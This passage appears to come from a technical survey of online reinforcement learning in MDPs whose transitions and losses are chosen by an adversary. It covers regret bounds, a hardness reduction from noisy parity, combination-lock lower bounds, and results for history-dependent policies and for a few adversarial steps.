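H√(K log A^(HS)) = √(H³SK log A).

The earlier example, with S = 10, A = 4 and H = 10, has 10⁶⁰ policies. Ignoring constants, the regret bound for it over 10,000 episodes is about 12,000, out of a maximum possible regret of 100,000.

The idea comes from Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2013), in *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions*. Their main theorem covers one continuous run instead of separate episodes. When the agent changes policy during such a run, it stays for a while in states that suit the old policy. Their version of Hedge therefore rarely switches policies, and they assume that the influence of past states fades at a steady rate. Neither precaution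 is needed with episodes, because each episode starts over.

*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* proves that no algorithm can achieve regret of lower order than the episodic bound. The proof divides the K episodes into about HS blocks, one for each combination of a state and a step. Within a block, the adversary steers every episode to that state at that step, where the agent faces a hard expert problem with A actions and losses of order H. Each block has about K/(HS) episodes, so it forces regret of order H√(K log A/(HS)), and the total over all blocks is of order √(H³SK log A). A single Markov policy can be the best one in every block, because each block involves its choice of action at a different state and step.

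### Why the computation is hard

Hedge as described must keep a weight for each of those 10⁶⁰ policies. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show that a fast substitute is unlikely to exist, because it would also solve learning parity with noise, a notoriously difficult problem.

In the parity problem, the learner sees n bits x₁, …, xₙ in each round and predicts a label y, which is 0 or 1. Each parity rule uses a fixed set of positions and predicts 1 if the bits there contain an odd number of ones. The learner has to do nearly as well as the best of the 2ⁿ parity rules, although even that rule may often be wrong. The fastest algorithm the paper cites for learning noisy parities takes time exponential in n/log n, and some cryptographic schemes rely on the problem being hard.

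The reduction turns each round into an episode on two parallel tracks, a and b:

1. The agent starts on track a and passes positions 1 to n in order.
2. If xᵢ = 1, the agent may stay on its track or switch at position i. If xᵢ = 0, it has to stay.
3. At the end, the agent loses y on track a and 1 − y on track b.

Each parity rule corresponds to a fixed policy that switches tracks at the rule's positions whenever it can. The policy ends on track b exactly when the rule predicts 1, and it incurs a loss of 1 exactly when the rule is wrong. For example, if the bits are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and the rule uses positions 1, 2 and 3, the policy switches at positions 1 and 3, can't switch at position 2, and finishes on track a. The rule predicts 0 because its positions contain two ones.

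Anyone with a fast low-regret algorithm for these MDPs could therefore run it on such episodes and predict 0 whenever it finished on track a. The predictions would have the same regret as the algorithm. This holds even though the MDP has only 2n + 2 states and the agent sees the available moves before each episode and all the losses afterwards.

So the obstacle is computing time rather than a lack of data. With n = 100, about 3,500 episodes are enough for Hedge to bring its average loss within 0.1 of the best rule's, but it would have to keep a weight for each of about 10³⁰ rules.

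Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour had claimed a similar hardness result in 2004, but their proof contained an error and they retracted it. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) strengthened the parity result to NP-hardness with only three steps per episode and deterministic transitions. The parity reduction needs a horizon that grows with the number of states, so the newer result shows that the hardness doesn't depend on a long horizon. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) extends the parity construction to Markov games, in which two players' actions together determine the next state.

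The parity reduction needs an adversary that controls both the transitions and the losses. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point to efficient algorithms for randomly generated graphs with adversarial losses. They also give an efficient algorithm for the case where the adversary chooses the graphs but each edge's loss has a fixed average. Its regret is of order n³√K for n nodes, even when measured against the best path in each episode.

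The paper also gives an efficient algorithm for an adversary that uses only G different graphs. Ignoring the number of layers and logarithms, its regret is of order G√K, which is sublinear in K when G grows more slowly than √K. The hardness result applies when G is of order K, and the paper leaves the range between open. Moves in these graphs are deterministic, so each node the agent reaches rules out every graph that would have led to a different node.

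Markov games also allow random moves. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) prove in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* that achieving sublinear regret in these games remains computationally hard even if the learner knows the game, and the opponent draws its policy from a small known set and reveals it after each episode.

### A lock that gives no sign of progress

If the agent sees only the states it visits and the rewards it receives, unlimited computing power doesn't help. In the combination lock from the section on exploration, a wrong action visibly sent the agent to the sink, so an optimistic learner could open the lock quickly. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, removed that signal. Here is a version without noise, close to the one in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*:

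- Every step after the first has two states. In each episode and at each step, the adversary tosses a coin to decide which of them is good and which is bad. The starting state is always good.
- From a good state, the secret action for that step leads to the next good state, and any other action leads to the next bad state.
- From a bad state, every action leads to the next bad state.
- The agent earns 1 if it takes the secret action in the good state at the last step, and nothing otherwise.

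The secret actions stay the same in every episode. Only the roles of the states change, and the agent can't see the roles. Whatever the agent does, the next state is equally likely to be either of the two, so the states it visits carry no information about whether its actions were correct. Its only clue is the final reward, which it gets only after H correct actions in a row. The A^H possible sequences therefore behave like the arms of a bandit with a single good arm.

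With A = 2 and H = 20 there are 1,048,576 action sequences. The best strategy tries a new one in each episode and fails about 524,000 times on average before it succeeds. In a run of 100,000 episodes, any algorithm loses at least 95,000 on average over the possible secrets. But the fixed Markov policy that takes the secret action at each step, regardless of state, earns 1 in every episode.

Noise makes the loss continue to grow after A^H episodes. Let the correct sequence pay 1 with probability 1/2 + ε and every other sequence with probability 1/2. The agent then needs about 1/ε² tries of each sequence to find the right one, or A^H/ε² episodes in all. If ε is a small multiple of √(A^H/K), K episodes are not enough, and the agent loses an amount of order

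εK = √(A^H K).

This requires K to be at least of order A^H, since ε can't exceed 1/2. In shorter runs the regret is of order K. Tian and colleagues prove this for two actions. Their bound is of order min{√(2^H K), K} and also holds for learners that remember earlier steps in the episode. With H = 20 and a gap of 0.1, the agent needs on the order of 100 million episodes.

To bring in the number of states, *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* divides the states into S/2 pairs. Each pair gets its own secret sequence and its own 2K/S episodes, so the total is

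(S/2) × √(A^H × 2K/S) = √(A^H SK/2).

The theorem has no condition on K, but it needs K to be at least of order A^H S so that every pair gets enough episodes. The pairs also need different starting states. If every episode starts in the same state, as the paper's protocol requires, the first step is used only to reach the right pair. The construction then gives A^(H−1) instead of A^H, which weakens the bound by a factor of √A.

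The same paper gives an algorithm that nearly matches the bound. Like Hedge, it keeps a weight for every deterministic Markov policy. After each episode, it updates the weights of all policies that would have taken the same actions in the visited states. If the episode's transitions are deterministic, the A^(HS) policies produce only A^H different action sequences, which is why the exponent is H instead of HS. The proof gives an upper bound of order √(H³A^H SK log A), which the paper states as √(A^H SK) up to logarithms. The upper and lower bounds share the exponential factor but differ by a power of H.

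None of this contradicts Jin and colleagues' guarantee of √K + Cᵖ. In the lock, the best-fitting fixed kernel moves to each of the two states with probability 1/2. The summed absolute difference between this kernel and each episode's deterministic kernel is 1 at nearly every step, so Cᵖ is about HK.

Liu and colleagues show that an adversary can force high regret without choosing a new kernel in every episode. In a Markov game of constant size, an opponent that follows the same policy with memory in every episode forces regret of order min{K, 2^H} against the best Markov policy, even if the learner sees the opponent's actions. The opponent uses its memory to imitate an environment whose true state the learner never sees. They also prove a lower bound of order min{K, 2^H}/H for an opponent that draws one of H Markov policies at random in each episode. A learner that can't see which kernel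 it faces can therefore incur high regret even when there are few distinct kernels.

### Which missing information causes the exponential

An agent that sees only its own trajectory doesn't observe the rewards of actions it didn't take or the transitions that would have followed them. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* separates the effects of missing each kind of information. The table gives regret against the best Markov policy, with rewards of up to 1 per step. The exponential bounds omit logarithms and powers of H.

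| Rewards the agent sees | Transitions the agent sees | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | √(H³SK log A) | √(H³SK log A) |
| Only its own | All | √(H³S²AK log A) | √(H³SAK) |
| All | Only its own | √(A^H SK) | √(A^(H−1) SK) |
| Only its own | Only its own | √(A^H SK) | √(A^H SK) |

The upper bound in the third row follows from the fourth, because an agent can ignore the extra rewards it sees.

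The lock with A = 2 and H = 20 shows why the transitions matter so much. Suppose the agent sees the full transition kernel after the first episode, but only the reward it earned itself. At each step, it can identify the bad state because both actions there lead to the same state, which is the next bad state. The secret action is the one that leads from the good state to the other next state. The agent can therefore identify the first 19 secret actions. It still has to find the last one, which affects only the reward, but it fails at most twice in total.

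Now suppose the agent sees every reward but only its own moves. After one episode it knows the last secret action, because it sees which choice would have earned the reward at the final step. It still does not know how to reach the good state. The first 19 actions could be any of 2¹⁹ = 524,288 sequences, so the agent fails about 262,000 times on average before finding the right one.

An agent that sees the kernel can also divide by the correct visit probability, so corrupted transitions no longer bias its importance-weighted reward estimates. Apart from the logarithm, a gap of √S remains between the bounds in the second row of the table, and the paper notes a similar gap when the kernel is fixed.

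The lower bound in that row has the same order as the one Darwiche Domingues and colleagues prove for an unknown kernel that may differ between steps but stays fixed across episodes. So if the agent sees each kernel afterwards, arbitrary changes in the kernel don't raise the known lower bound above that of ordinary learning. The lower bounds in the first two rows hold even if the agent knows all the kernels in advance.

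### Policies with memory

The table compares the agent with Markov policies, but if the kernel changes between episodes, a policy that remembers earlier states can do much better, as the example with states u, v and w showed. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows that the optimal policy under adversarial kernels must depend on the history. When the learner is judged against such policies, seeing the transitions no longer removes the exponential.

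For example, suppose the adversary moves the agent through 20 states that spell out a random 20-bit string, whatever the agent does. The agent then chooses between two actions, one of which gives a reward of 1. The correct action depends on the whole string, and the adversary chose it for each string in advance by tossing a coin. A policy that uses the whole string can get the reward in every episode, but the agent has to guess whenever it sees a new string. In 100,000 episodes it sees about 95,400 different strings, so it loses about 47,700 in total reward. Seeing all the transitions and rewards after each episode doesn't help, because they reveal the correct action only for the string that just appeared. The agent does fine compared with Markov policies, since a policy that uses only the last bit is right little more than half the time.

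Liu and colleagues prove the general version for Markov games in which the opponent reveals its policy after each episode. Their algorithm has regret of order √(H⁴S²AK), up to logarithmic factors, relative to the best Markov policy, whatever policies the opponent uses. Even an opponent limited to deterministic Markov policies can force any algorithm to have regret of order min{K, 2^H} relative to the best history-dependent policy.

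When the agent sees only its own trajectory, Wang and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of order

√((SA)^H K)

for history-dependent regret. (They write K for the horizon and T for the number of episodes, so the exponent in their formula is K.)

Counting policies gives an upper bound of the same order. Under a deterministic policy, the past states determine the past actions, so the policy can be written as a rule that assigns an action to each sequence of states. There are about S^H such sequences if the starting state may also vary. The logarithm of the number of policies is therefore of order S^H log A, compared with HS log A for Markov policies. Substituting this into the calculation behind the Markov bound replaces A^H S with A^H S^H, up to powers of H and logarithms. For S = A = 2 and H = 20, the factor under the square root rises from about 2 million to about 10¹².

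A weaker benchmark makes the problem much easier. Tian and colleagues compare the learner with the minimax value of the game, the most it could secure against the most harmful opponent. Their algorithm's regret against this benchmark is of order K^(2/3), with no exponential factor, even though the learner never sees the opponent's actions. But the benchmark can be very easy to meet. In the combination lock, a hostile opponent could send the agent to the bad state every time, so the minimax value is 0 and an agent that never finds the secret has no regret.

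### If only a few steps are adversarial

The lock needs an adversary that interferes at nearly every step. In many systems, only a few points are vulnerable, such as one unreliable router in a network. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* allows arbitrary transitions at a fixed set of Λ steps and assumes a fixed, unknown kernel at the others. Rewards may be adversarial at every step. The agent sees only its own trajectory but knows which steps have adversarial transitions.

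The method described earlier for one such step extends to Λ steps by keeping a separate occupancy measure for each combination of outcomes, so the exponential growth is in Λ and not in H. The leading term of its history-dependent regret is

HS^Λ √(KSA^(Λ+1)),

up to logarithms. If the adversarial steps are consecutive, the abstract improves this to H√(K(SA)^(Λ+1)). The detailed theorem has S^(Λ+2) under the root instead of S^(Λ+1), and the proof sketch supports the larger exponent, so anyone who needs the exact power of S should use the theorem.

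Against Markov policies, a second algorithm removes the exponential dependence on S when the steps are consecutive. On reaching the vulnerable block, it chooses a complete plan for the block, with an action for every state and step. One episode then gives information about all the plans that would have taken the same actions. The regret is at most of order

H√(KS³A^(Λ+1)) + H³S²A + √(H⁴S²AK),

again up to logarithms. The first algorithm runs in time polynomial in S^Λ and A^Λ, but the paper gives no efficient version of the second.

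The lock shows that the exponent Λ + 1 on A is necessary. The adversary reshuffles the good and bad states at Λ consecutive steps, and the action after those steps determines the reward. The agent must therefore get Λ + 1 actions right without any sign of progress, which forces regret of order √(A^(Λ+1) K). If all H − 1 transitions are adversarial, then Λ = H − 1 and this is the earlier bound with A^H.

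With A = S = 2 and H = 20, two adversarial steps in a row leave eight action sequences to tell apart instead of about a million. Over 100,000 episodes, the Markov bound on regret is about 470,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with a maximum possible regret of 2 million. Most of the bound comes from its last term, which is present even without adversarial transitions. The upper bound for fully adversarial transitions is vacuous at this length.

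An agent that doesn't know which steps are vulnerable can run one copy of the algorithm for every possible set of Λ steps. With H = 20 and Λ = 2, there are 190 copies. A bandit algorithm chooses which copy to follow in each episode, and occasional random choices give every copy data. This raises regret's dependence on K from √K to K^(2/3), which the paper suggests may be more than necessary.

Counting vulnerable steps works better than measuring a budget if the adversary changes the transitions at the same step in every episode, because a guarantee of √K + Cᵖ is then linear in K (see the section on corrupted transitions). The budget works better if the adversary replaces the whole kernel in 100 episodes out of 100,000. Cᵖ is then at most 200H, so the guarantee stays of order √K plus a term that doesn't grow with K. But every transition is vulnerable in this attack, so Λ is H − 1 and the bound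 based on the number of adversarial steps is exponential in H.
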